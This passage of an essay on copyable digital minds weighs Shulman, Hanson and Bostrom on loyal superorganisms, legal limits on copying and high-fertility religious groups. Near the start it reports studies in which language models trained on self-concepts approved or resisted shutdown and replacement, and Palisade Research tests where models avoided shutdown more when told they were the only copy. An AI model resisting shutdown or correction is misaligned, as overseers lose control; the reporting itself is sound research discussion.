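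Even a founder who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make her copies care about one another. Suppose she makes two copies, and one can gain 1 by making the other lose 3. A selfish copy would do it, but the founder values both equally and would count it as a net loss of 2, so she should try to change her own attitudes before copying herself. Shulman expected groups to use their training experiments for this purpose too.

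Experiments on language models suggest that such attitudes may be fairly easy to change in some minds. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its family of related models, its goal, its preferences or the process currently running. The statements expressed no wishes or values. They then asked each version whether it would approve shutting itself down so that another system could take over its work, and whether it would approve copying itself when this had no practical benefit.

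| What "I" refers to | Approves replacement by an identical system | Approves replacement by an unrelated system | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Models that identified with something a copy could share became more willing to give way to a copy and to make more copies. A superorganism needs both dispositions, and here a single belief about identity produced them. But the models were making choices in imaginary situations, and each version came from a single training run, so the results show little about how an upload with a human fear of death would behave.

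The same training also made models protect whatever they identified with. Models that identified with their preferences became 24 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace those preferences. Group members like these might be willing to die for the group but still resist the changes it needed to stay competitive.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) finds signs of concern for copies in tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Models that already tried to avoid being shut down did so more often when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. The models were told both things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the lack of other copies made the difference.

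### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agreed that coordination could bring large gains but denied that minds needed shared values to get most of them. People already coordinate through property, contracts and trade. For centuries, farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land faced starvation, and more efficient farmers took their place without the losers having to care about the winners.

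Uploads could make even better contracts, because they could agree to the terms of a copy's life before it began. The copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its machine. Hanson expected this to select for minds that accepted such terms peacefully, which he thought was a much smaller change than devotion to a superorganism. Uploads would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from stealing from them or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of one mind would cost little extra.

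Contracts are a good answer to the argument from peak states. A lawyer who expected to make hundreds of one-hour copies could agree in advance to their deletion, and the machine's owner could enforce the agreement. Contracts are less useful for keeping a lineage small, because a member can hide extra copies. They also depend on courts, and Shulman was partly concerned with piracy, politics and war, where courts may be weak or absent.

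Small advantages can also work against a superorganism. If it loses 5 percent of its output to loyalty tests and constant replacement, while an otherwise equal rival loses 3 percent to contracts, the rival wins. Hanson suspected that loyalty would have hidden drawbacks as well. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so making them much more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

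He also objected that a single template would lose what its copies learned. Suppose a thousand copies of one mind spend a year in a thousand different jobs. If the group picks one of them as the new template and deletes the others, it loses the experience of 999 jobs. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than the copy that specialised in it. The loss is small when all the copies do the same job, since they mostly learn the same things. A group could keep one template for every job, but then it would have to test the loyalties of a thousand templates as they diverged.

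The value of continued learning is still an open question in AI research. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers argue that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulator that a mind must keep updating what it knows. If they are right, a fixed template would gradually become outdated. But Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones, is "totally curable". A cure would help one template hold the skills needed for many jobs.

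Copies with identical values can still fail to coordinate. Two copies may both want to keep a client but leave the client's letter unanswered because each assumes the other has replied. *What fully automated firms will look like* offers a more optimistic picture, in which Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, so that no manager pursues private aims or lacks the judgment to see what matters most. That could remove many conflicts of interest, but each copy would still have to find out what the others knew and were doing.

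Hanson attributed to Shulman the idea that a large mind's values fit in a small file, which every part of a group could easily store. Hanson doubted that values could be separated so cleanly from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

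He saw the same difficulty in nature and in human organisations. Values are shared more fully within a single brain than within a family or a species, and more fully within a team or a firm than within a nation. He concluded that groups of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's loyal groups, but that nothing suggested a single group would cover the world. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nations and firms have never been able to reset their members to an earlier state. Shulman claimed that copying would remove one of the main reasons why large organisations lose cohesion.

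Hanson and Shulman are closer on groups of moderate size. Hanson accepted that it might be efficient to train one mind intensively and fill a whole occupation with its copies, which would find it easier to coordinate. In *The Age of Em*, he expects uploads to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. He expects clans to borrow money and negotiate wages as units, and to discourage their members from competing with one another, which would allow some of the restraint that Shulman described. He thinks favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than family favouritism is now, and that uploads would need strong policies against it.

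### How fast copies diverge, and what it costs to merge them

Part of this disagreement is about facts that nobody can measure until uploads exist, such as how long a copy can work before it stops sharing the group's aims, and how many resources it takes to update the template with what a copy has learned.

If the group must replace its members every month to keep them loyal, and each replacement must relearn the job, a 10 percent productivity advantage disappears when relearning takes more than about 2.7 days a month. If the group could easily add each copy's new skills to the template, it would avoid most of that loss, and Hanson's objection about local learning would largely fail. If copies stayed loyal for decades, the group could let them specialise and would rarely need to replace them.

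A superorganism fares worst if its copies diverge quickly and their learning can't be merged. It could still use short-lived copies for simple tasks, but long, varied careers would turn its members into different people. Contracts would be the better way to organise work that requires such careers.

These facts would largely settle whether restraint can last, though not whether contracts are cheap to enforce or whether copies with the same aims can manage a large organisation well. One member that changed its mind and found spare machines could start a lineage that outgrew the rest, just as a few willing copiers could outgrow a reluctant majority. A group could stop this at the first copy by replacing its members every week. If it left them running for years, it would need some other way to catch every defector.

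## Limiting reproduction by law or agreement

A government trying to stop willing copiers from taking over would face the same difficulty as a lineage guarding against defectors, because a single mind it missed could multiply until its copies outnumbered everyone else. Bostrom doubted that any society could keep such minds from appearing. He argued that a society would have to make rapid copying less rewarding, and that only a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top) could do so for long.

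### Why Bostrom wanted to change the rewards

Bostrom worried mainly about what the most successful minds would be like. In one of his scenarios, uploads save money by renting skills from specialised programs instead of keeping their own. They rent arithmetic first, then language, and finally even the making of personal decisions. More efficient rivals displace uploads that insist on doing these things themselves. The economy might end up full of complex, productive software, none of it conscious. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work, because friendship, music and games would reduce their output. Bostrom calls minds that keep both consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic".

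Play might survive without help if it signalled a useful quality, as a peacock's tail signals the bird's health. Bostrom doubted this because many animal displays serve to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also certify its qualities with fewer resources than any display would take. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth in public.

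Bostrom gave two reasons a society might be unable to prevent purely competitive minds from arising. Some people alive today would already qualify, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them. Others might become purely competitive as they learned or upgraded themselves. He suggested that an upload could copy itself before upgrading and give the copy the power to undo the upgrade. This would catch unwanted changes, but an upload that wanted to become more competitive would choose an overseer who agreed.

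The remaining option is to change which traits help minds multiply. Laws already help to determine this, and a trait that spreads under one tax code may die out under another. Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic minds could be defeated. They could go extinct, or their share of population and wealth could dwindle. The laws should have different aims depending on which defeat they are meant to prevent. A smaller share isn't always a loss, since 1 percent of an economy of 10,000 is twice as much as half of an economy of 100. Bostrom was therefore willing to tolerate useful competitors, such as unconscious robots that own property, if eudaemonic minds ended up with more.

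Eudaemonic minds might be expected to pay for their own survival, much as people now pay for their own holidays. Bostrom had three doubts about leaving the matter to markets:

- Property rights might fail, and most of space has no owner yet.
- Values might not last. If one eudaemonic mind in a thousand became a pure competitor each year and none changed back, half would be gone in about 690 years.
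- Free-riding might leave too little money for the purpose, because everyone who wants eudaemonic minds to survive can leave the cost to others.

He preferred taxing outsourcing to banning it, since renting skills is often the most efficient way to get work done. The tax could pay for a subsidy to eudaemonic minds. Suppose the wealth of pure workers grows by 10 percent a year and that of eudaemonic minds by 8 percent. Their shares of total wealth will hold steady if the annual tax and subsidy rates on wealth add up to 2 percent. If eudaemonic minds own half the wealth, a 1 percent tax on the workers funds a 1 percent subsidy. If they own a tenth, the workers have nine times as much wealth, so a 0.2 percent tax funds a 1.8 percent subsidy. Officials would have to tell the two types apart, and pure workers might fake hobbies to collect the subsidy.

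### Caps, taxes, endowments and votes

Governments could also regulate copying directly. The table shows how several rules would affect the thousand uploads, ten of whom double their lineages every month while the other 990 never copy themselves. All of them work as lawyers, start on 100 a year and cost 12 a year to run. Employment is inversely proportional to the square of the wage, so halving the wage quadruples the number of jobs.

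| Rule | When the ten lineages become the majority |
|---|---|
| No limit | After 7 months |
| The government issues 100 permits a year, and uploads can sell them | After almost 10 years |
| Each mind, including each copy, may make one copy every ten years | After 70 years |
| Each of the thousand lineages may add one copy every ten years | After about 980 years |
| No lineage may have more than 98 members | Never |
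| Each copy pays a tax of 60 a year | Never |
| Each copy must start with 240 in savings, which its parent may not borrow | After about 18 years |
| Copies share their original's vote | After 7 months, but with only 1 percent of the votes |

A cap directly removes the difference in copying rates, because a lineage stops growing once it reaches its limit. The cap's effect depends on who receives the permits to copy. If uploads can sell their permits, the 990 that are unwilling to copy themselves earn money, but the ten willing ones buy every permit and still become the majority. If every new copy gets its own permit, the lineages grow exponentially again, but more slowly.

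Lineages could get around a cap by hiding copies or by altering them until they passed for new people. Under the 98-member limit, scanning one more willing person would create an eleventh lineage, and the eleven together could reach 1,078 members and outnumber the 990. A lineage could also run one mind a thousand times faster, so that it did the work of many but counted as one member.

Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and copies rather than forbid them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax makes further copies unprofitable. With a tax of 60, the willing lawyers stop copying when the wage reaches 72, and their lineages together have about 940 members. Dividing the revenue among the thousand originals gives each about 56 a year. A lawyer who never copies herself then has an income of about 128, more than the 100 she earned at the start. If employment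 rose only with the inverse square root of the wage, a tax of 14 would be enough to keep the ten willing lawyers' lineages in the minority.

Each copy pays 60 of the 72 it earns and keeps 12. Hanson acknowledged in a footnote that, counted copy by copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also thought especially heavy taxes on uploads were unwise, because people are more likely to rebel when a society exploits them and sets them apart. A flat tax would not stop an unusually productive lineage from copying itself. If its members did twice as much work as other lawyers, they could pay the tax and keep copying until the ordinary wage fell to 36. Hidden copies and faster minds would make this rule ineffective too.

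Shulman and Bostrom suggested that a parent might have to post a bond large enough to meet its offspring's needs. At 5 percent interest, savings of 240 would earn 12 a year, enough to pay a copy's running costs indefinitely, so the copy would keep its machine if it lost its job. The rule would remove the advantage of copying on credit or at public expense, but lineages that save for copies would still outgrow those that don't. It could also push wages below 12, because minds whose machines are already paid for can work for very little.

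A parent might evade the rule by disguising a loan, or by deleting the copy and taking the money back. Short-lived copies would be a bigger loophole. An hour of running time costs only 0.0014, so a bond that covered just the copy's planned lifespan would hardly restrain a lineage that did its work using copies that each ran for an hour.

Under the voting rule, which Shulman and Bostrom also suggested, creators share their voting power with their copies. After seven months, each willing lineage has 128 members with 1/128 of a vote each. The rule removes one reason to copy and stops the copiers from getting enough votes to repeal the other rules, but it does not slow copying itself. It would be hard on a copy that had lived its own life for 50 years and still had a tiny fraction of a vote. A wealthy lineage could avoid the rule by building new minds that weren't copies of anyone but reliably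 supported its cause.

### Guaranteed income and unlimited copying

Welfare payments could widen the growth gap by paying for copies that could not support themselves. Suppose a government divides 100,000 a year equally among its residents. With a thousand residents, each gets 100. If the ten who are willing to copy themselves do so every month, and their copies do the same, the annual payment falls to 44 each after seven months and to less than 9 after ten. It would no longer support a biological human who needed 50 a year by the seventh month, or an upload that needed 12 by the tenth.

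Dividing the money according to need would not save the humans. Digital minds might live so cheaply that the sum needed to keep a human alive for one more day could support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a society would have to favour humans over digital minds with an equal or stronger claim, restrict copying, or do some of both. Paying a fixed sum to each lineage would end the public subsidy for copying, but the 128 members of a lineage willing to copy itself would get less than 1 each. Such a rule could leave copies destitute because of a decision their parent made.

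To judge whether it is fair to restrict digital minds in ways that people would not accept for themselves, Shulman and Bostrom proposed asking what rules humans would adopt if they could reproduce as easily. If someone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would very likely limit its use, since a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. On this test, a limit on copying can respond to an ability that humans lack without treating digital minds as inferior.

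Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compared such limits with campaign finance laws, which may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech. They offered their propositions tentatively. One is that a guaranteed income would require regulating reproduction in the short run, whereas among humans the problem would take far longer to appear. Another is that firms and states may create digital minds without the sympathy parents usually feel, so the law should prevent the creation of minds that would have bad lives. They also doubted that consent was enough protection, because if employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could agree to everything and copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

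### Finding hidden copies

Nearly all of these rules fail if lineages can hide copies. Finding hidden copies might mean less privacy for everyone, as Hughes accepted in his debate with Hanson. To reduce the loss of privacy, Bostrom and Shulman suggested a digital inspector that could search a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. If the inspector's code were public, owners could check how it worked. But inspectors must first know that a computer exists, and better encryption might make some activities harder to detect.

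Limits may also be hard to enforce by punishing individuals, because a member of a superorganism may not care whether it is jailed or deleted. Bostrom and Shulman thought that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. For example, confiscating a lineage's machines would hurt the lineage even if none of its members feared death.

### Whether limits need a singleton

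A country that solved these problems at home could still fall behind one that never tried. In the earlier example, a country that keeps eudaemonic minds at half of its wealth grows by 9 percent a year, while a rival full of pure workers grows by 10 percent. The first country's size relative to its rival halves about every 76 years. If it protects only a tenth, it grows by 9.8 percent, and the halving takes about 380 years. Bostrom warned that the long run might arrive quickly among uploads. If economies doubled every month and protection slowed one country's growth by a tenth, that country would be half the size of an initially equal rival after ten months, and about a thousandth of its size after a little over eight years. Governments that expected this might drop their protections before anyone overtook them.

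Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control evolution, because only a singleton has no rivals to fall behind. His definition includes a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance and even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. A world body that did nothing but break up dangerous concentrations of power would count, as long as nobody could defy it. A singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules.

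In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discussed what he called an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi argued that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future.

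The first two overlap with Bostrom's singleton. An alliance that could stop all members and outsiders from copying too fast would be a singleton in his sense, so this part of the disagreement is partly about words. Assadi's examples are still useful because they involve cooperation without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. Governments also cooperated to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both cases were probably easier than limiting copies would be, since a boat is hard to hide and giving up CFCs did little to slow a country's growth.

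Rivals can fail to agree even when an agreement would benefit them all. Suppose two countries both believe that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 percent of the disputed territory, but the extra territory would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. A treaty limiting copying has a similar weakness, because a country that cheated for a few months might become too strong for the others to punish. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries hand over large deposits before a treaty begins and lose them if they break it. For a copying treaty, the deposit would have to be worth more than the growth a country could gain from those few months of cheating.

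Shulman and Bostrom also imagined treaty bots, machines that would enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either country. Both countries would have to trust the design. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons that never existed. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the less skilled country design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, which works only if the less skilled country can build a good enough bot.

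Shulman described joint inspection teams that might suit rivals who distrust each other. Each side would contribute copies of minds it trusted, and the team would look for violations everywhere. Members could send only short, public messages, so they couldn't pass on secrets in code, and the team would regularly return to earlier saved states. Any member could raise the alarm. Enough of these teams could unite many rival groups into a singleton, which might protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that values become harder to share as groups get larger. His objection has less force here because team members need to agree only about the treaty, though each side must still trust its own inspectors.

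Of Assadi's three possibilities, only a strong defensive advantage clearly does not require a singleton. A well-defended community could limit copying regardless of what its neighbours did. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them for a long time. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another.

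A group that limited its own copying and defended its resources would be safe from extinction, but fast copiers elsewhere could still claim all the unowned resources, so its share would shrink as Bostrom feared. Its defences would also have to hold against a neighbour that kept growing, and an attacker a million times its size would be much harder to keep out than one ten times its size. Bostrom and Shulman thought rivals might race for the resources of space before attacking anyone, because coercion would be easy once one side was overwhelmingly strong.

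Assadi offered a way to combine these doubts. If an evolutionary future is certain without at least one of the three safeguards, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance gets at least 12.5 percent. To get the minimum below 1 percent, they would need to give each about a 79 percent chance. The result leaves out the possibility that human extinction comes first, and it rests on the claim that competition always prevails when all three are missing. Assadi noted that many costly practices survive today, perhaps because technology changes before selection can remove them. Copyable minds would weaken this protection, since selection among them could take months.

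Creating a world government could also make matters worse. Bostrom acknowledged that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. Assadi quoted Caplan's argument that such a regime could stagnate without being overtaken, because it would have no competitors. Its rulers would also have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, because there would be no freer country to observe. Assadi thought that encouraging coordination between countries might be more promising than promoting a world government. He also wondered how much anyone could achieve, because if competition usually defeats deliberate choices, it may also defeat a decision to encourage coordination.

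### The case for free reproduction

In 1994 Hanson thought that a ban would only delay uploads, because some country would eventually develop them unless a world government or a strong international agreement prevented it. Even then, people might make copies in secret. He also thought that delay would make the change more sudden, because the supporting technologies would improve in the meantime, and that a sudden change could cause wars and other unrest.

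More recently, Hanson has argued that humanity needs the competition that limits on reproduction would suppress. He believes the world now has too few distinct cultures, under too little pressure, for selection to remove harmful habits. As a result, he thinks, the dominant culture is drifting toward failure. He expects world population to start falling within a few decades, and innovation to stall for a long time afterwards. If people develop digital minds before then, free competition among them could restore the missing pressure. Hanson thinks governments that limited reproduction to prevent selection would have to manage cultural change themselves, and he doubts they would do it well.

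Selection would probably remove cultures that could not sustain themselves, but the cultures that replaced them would not necessarily be better to live in. Farming, for example, spread even though early farmers had poor health. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the present culture than as a reason to welcome whatever replaces it. Limits on copying would still allow some kinds of selection, because minds could imitate successful customs and firms could fail.

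Hanson also objects to controlling digital minds so that they keep serving humans and never depart from human culture. People teach their children but let them change the culture as adults, and he thinks denying digital minds the same freedom looks a lot like slavery. A limit on copying is milder, since it need not control what a mind believes or whom it works for. However, Shulman and Bostrom also considered designing new minds to support humans' privileges. They thought the resulting arrangement might be defensible, but recognised that shaping a mind's preferences to secure its consent might still be wrong.

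### Whether lives at subsistence are worth having

Limits on copying look much less attractive to someone who thinks the extra minds would have good lives. Hanson argued about this with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who wanted to avoid a Malthusian future. In a comment, Hanson suggested that Armstrong must think most animals and most people in history would have been better off never existing, and that Armstrong wanted to stop change so that people like himself would stay in charge. He added that even if minds often ended, they might not often be afraid, because fear of death depends on how a mind thinks about death.

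Armstrong replied that he would have preferred better past lives to more of them. He welcomed many kinds of change, and would accept a future without mathematicians, men, white people or any copy of himself if that prevented a world full of death with little individual choice. He also denied that his view required him to regret his ancestors' lives. He argued that people could use a moral theory to make choices about the future without using it to judge whether the past should have happened.

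Hanson was asked to compare his scenario with life now. He said it sounded good to him, because it would add trillions of uploads with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and the uploads' quality of life would be similar.

A crude calculation shows how much depends on the income at which a life becomes worth living. We can value each lawyer's life at its income minus a neutral level, at which life is neither good nor bad, and compare the original thousand lawyers, who earn 100 each, with the roughly 69,400 who would work for 12 each if nobody limited copying.

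| Neutral income | Total value of 1,000 lives at 100 | Total value of 69,400 lives at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 138,800 |
| 11 | 89,000 | 69,400 |
| 13 | 87,000 | −69,400 |

Changing the neutral level by one or two units reverses the result, and nobody knows how to measure that level so precisely for an upload. Armstrong probably wouldn't accept the first row as a reason to create the copies, because he doesn't think having more lives makes up for their lower quality.

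Asking the copies whether their lives are worth living might not settle the question. Another participant suggested that people who stay alive reveal that they find life worth living. Others pointed out that some people stay alive mainly to help someone else, and one said that she did not want to die but could not see why anyone would create another person to live the life she had lived. Selection among copyable minds would favour those glad to exist on very little. Their approval might be sincere, but the survivors would find their lives acceptable however hard those lives were. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advised against creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

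In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson told readers who still wanted to disown such descendants after studying their lives in detail, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." This uncertainty is a reason to start with strict limits, because a government can issue more permits later but can reduce the number of copies quickly only by switching minds off. The argument is weaker if maintaining the limits requires a world government that nobody can later remove. And if Hanson is right that the copies' lives would be worth living, each month of strict limits prevents a great many of them.

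## What high-fertility human groups show

Even without a law against copying, willing copiers could stop multiplying if their copies lost interest in it. Nobody can yet measure how often that would happen. The closest evidence comes from religious groups that have had very large families for generations, because demographers know roughly how many of their children stayed in the group and how many children those children had. Hanson and Bostrom both cited one of these groups, the Hutterites, who averaged about nine children per family.

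### How Hutterite families shrank

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise adults. They share property and live in farming colonies, mostly in western Canada. When a colony approaches 150 members, it buys land and about half of them move there. Bostrom cited a 1953 study by Eaton and Mayer, and noted that Hutterites opposed all birth control and saw large families as a divine blessing. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* puts the average at about ten children for married women born up to the early 1900s. In 1950 the Hutterite birth rate was 45.9 per thousand people.

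According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, the researcher John Hostetler found that 98 percent of Hutterites stayed in the group into the 1970s. A group with nine children per family and almost no one leaving seems certain to keep growing quickly.

By 1971 the Hutterite birth rate had fallen to 38.4 per thousand, and by 1990 Hutterite women were having only 4.8 children each. Researchers attributed the drop to later marriages, smaller families and more departures. In 2024 there were 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies in North America. Nobody counted them in 2009, but typical colony sizes suggest a population between 47,000 and 55,000, which implies growth of 0.4 to 1.4 percent a year since then. Even at the higher rate, the population would take almost 50 years to double.

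*Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* used a church register to follow women in one of the three main Hutterite branches. Married women had more children in each generation up to those born in 1926–30, then fewer, especially between the ages of 30 and 39. Couples who don't limit their families usually keep having children at those ages, so many of the later women had probably decided they had enough. They were still Hutterites, so a group can keep its members, faith and way of life while losing the high fertility that made it grow.

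The design of the colonies may have contributed to falling Hutterite birth rates. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, pointed out that colonies follow a fairly standard building plan, so a Hutterite couple can't simply add a room as an Amish couple can. Amish America's *New JPAC Issue Released* describes an apparent link between falling birth rates and the pace at which new colonies form. Either could influence the other, since smaller families fill a colony more slowly and a shortage of new colonies might discourage large families.

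### Why the Amish are still growing

The Amish, another Anabaptist group, have mostly avoided this decline. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them live in North America, 32 percent more than in 2017. That is about 3.1 percent a year, which doubles a population in 22 years. *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) shows slightly faster growth over a longer period, from 177,910 people in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025, a doubling time of just under 21 years. The latest annual increase was only 2.5 percent, but one year of estimates is too little to establish a slowdown.

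The demographer Cory Anderson, who has studied records of about 90 percent of the Amish, told Penn State that Amish women average 6.1 children and that about 85 percent of people born Amish stay Amish. Departures seem to have become rarer in recent years. Converts add little to the population, since Anderson found only 154 in the past 70 or 80 years.

Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) checked such figures in *Amish fertility in the United States* by comparing Amish directories with a national survey. The survey doesn't ask about religion, so they looked for people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch at home and, in narrower samples, also had no telephone or lived on a farm. Both sources gave just over six children per woman, close to an earlier estimate for women born in the 1950s.

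The strictest Amish may be having the most children. In a small sample of Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without phones, birth rates within marriage implied about 11 children per woman, with no sign of birth control. Broader samples showed modest signs of it. Shetler and Anderson found that family size also varied with the attitudes of Amish neighbours, so parents are not the only influence even inside the group. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2025) reports that Anderson and Bacon consider future Amish growth uncertain and see some evidence of a gradual fall in births.

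Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States, like the Amish, are an exception to the general decline in fertility. N-IUSSP's *Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States* estimates that Yiddish-speaking women, most of them Ultra-Orthodox, averaged 6.6 children between 2000 and 2021, with a slight rise in the second decade. Fertility among Hebrew speakers in the same country fell from three or four children to two or three.

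If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years while the rest of the United States stayed at about 340 million people, they would become half the population in a little over 190 years. But a group's fertility can fall well within that time, as it did among the Hutterites, whose families shrank by half in about 30 years.

### Whether inherited fertility must raise population growth

Some researchers think the whole human population will eventually follow the Amish pattern, because people from large families tend to have more children. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) presents a population forecast based on this idea. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. For the number of children people have in modern societies, most estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

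Heritability can change with the environment. In a study of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before families began to shrink, but up to 40 or 50 percent during the decline. Collins and Page argue that earlier selection had removed most of the genetic differences that affected family size. In their account, other genetic differences began to affect it when contraception and new attitudes to children arrived, because people's responses to these changes depended partly on their genes.

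Their forecast uses an equation from animal breeding. From one generation to the next,

change in fertility = heritability × (family size of the average child − family size of the average woman)

The two averages differ because large families contain more children. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but the average child grows up in a family of four. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events, which makes the difference exactly one child. With a heritability of 0.3, average fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation. A country averaging 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1, roughly the replacement level, in 60 years.

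The equation applies only once a country has completed its shift to small families. For the late 2090s, it gives a world average of 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations method of the time. The projected world population in 2100 rises from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

So far, fertility has fallen instead of rising. In the United States, which completed the shift long ago, it fell from slightly over 2 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.66, whereas the equation implied a rise of about 0.05 every five years. Recent estimates already put world fertility near 2.2, and according to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post by Hanson, the forecast did not have it rising until about 2060. Hanson also noted that fertility did not recover in this way during the centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined.

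Collins and Page had warned that the forecast assumed no new shocks or lifestyles that reduced births. They also argued that fertility would eventually recover, because the growing groups have already kept their large families despite contraception, paid work for women and low child mortality, and only a new kind of influence could make them stop. This is plausible, but new influences have appeared regularly for more than a century, and we can't tell from the argument when they will run out.

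Vogl found some evidence of the effect. As a country's fertility approaches replacement level, the link between parents' and children's family sizes strengthens and pushes average fertility up. In the past, though, that push has been too small to stop fertility from declining.

### When a high-fertility group shrinks

The most direct reply to the forecast is *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a short paper in *Demography* by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022). They accept that parents pass on their habits but deny that this guarantees growth. Their model counts only women, so replacement means one daughter each. High-fertility women average more than one daughter and low-fertility women average less than one. A daughter usually has the same fertility type as her mother, but she may switch to the other.

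In the simplest version, daughters of low-fertility women never switch. The high-fertility type then shrinks, and the whole population eventually shrinks with it, if

share of daughters who keep the habit × daughters per high-fertility woman < 1

Suppose women in some group average six children, and three-fifths of those children stay and keep the group's habits. Each woman then has 3.6 retained children. The group needs only two per woman to replace itself, because every child has two parents, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 each generation. If only one-fifth stay, each woman has 1.2 retained children, and the group shrinks by 40 percent each generation despite its large families. These figures assume that members have children only with each other, that all the children survive to become parents, and that nobody joins from outside.

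| Group | Children per woman | Share retained | Retained children per woman | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with high retention | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Example with low retention | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Amish today | 6.1 | 85% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Hutterites at mid-century | 9 | 98% | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The Amish are far from the point where their population would start to shrink. If family size stayed the same, two-thirds of their children could leave before growth stopped. If retention stayed at 85 percent, family size could fall to about 2.4 children. But that 85 percent includes everyone who remains Amish, whether or not they have large families. The Hutterites were even further from shrinking at mid-century, but moved much of the way toward it within a generation.

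Arenberg and colleagues also let daughters switch between high and low fertility in both directions. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom also become high-fertility women. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility women. These rates imply that the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 percent each generation, even though daughters closely resemble their mothers and high-fertility women make up about three-quarters of the population.

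That last figure matters for Hanson's argument because it means that the more fertile type can become a large majority of a shrinking population. Imperfect inheritance weakens the prediction of endless growth much more than the prediction about which type will be in the majority. The more fertile type still never becomes the whole population, because some daughters switch in every generation.

The habits of the most fertile groups can also weaken. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, which have about 60 percent of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of the countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups in India, defined by region, religion, education and whether women lived in a city. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but the number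 of children women had over their lifetimes fell by about 20 percent in both groups between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Collins and Page said that cultural change could delay or alter the recovery, and Arenberg and colleagues accepted that a group that has enough children and loses few members might still drive population growth. The Amish are such a group today. The remaining dispute is whether any group will stay that way for the two centuries it would need to become a majority.

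### From children to copies

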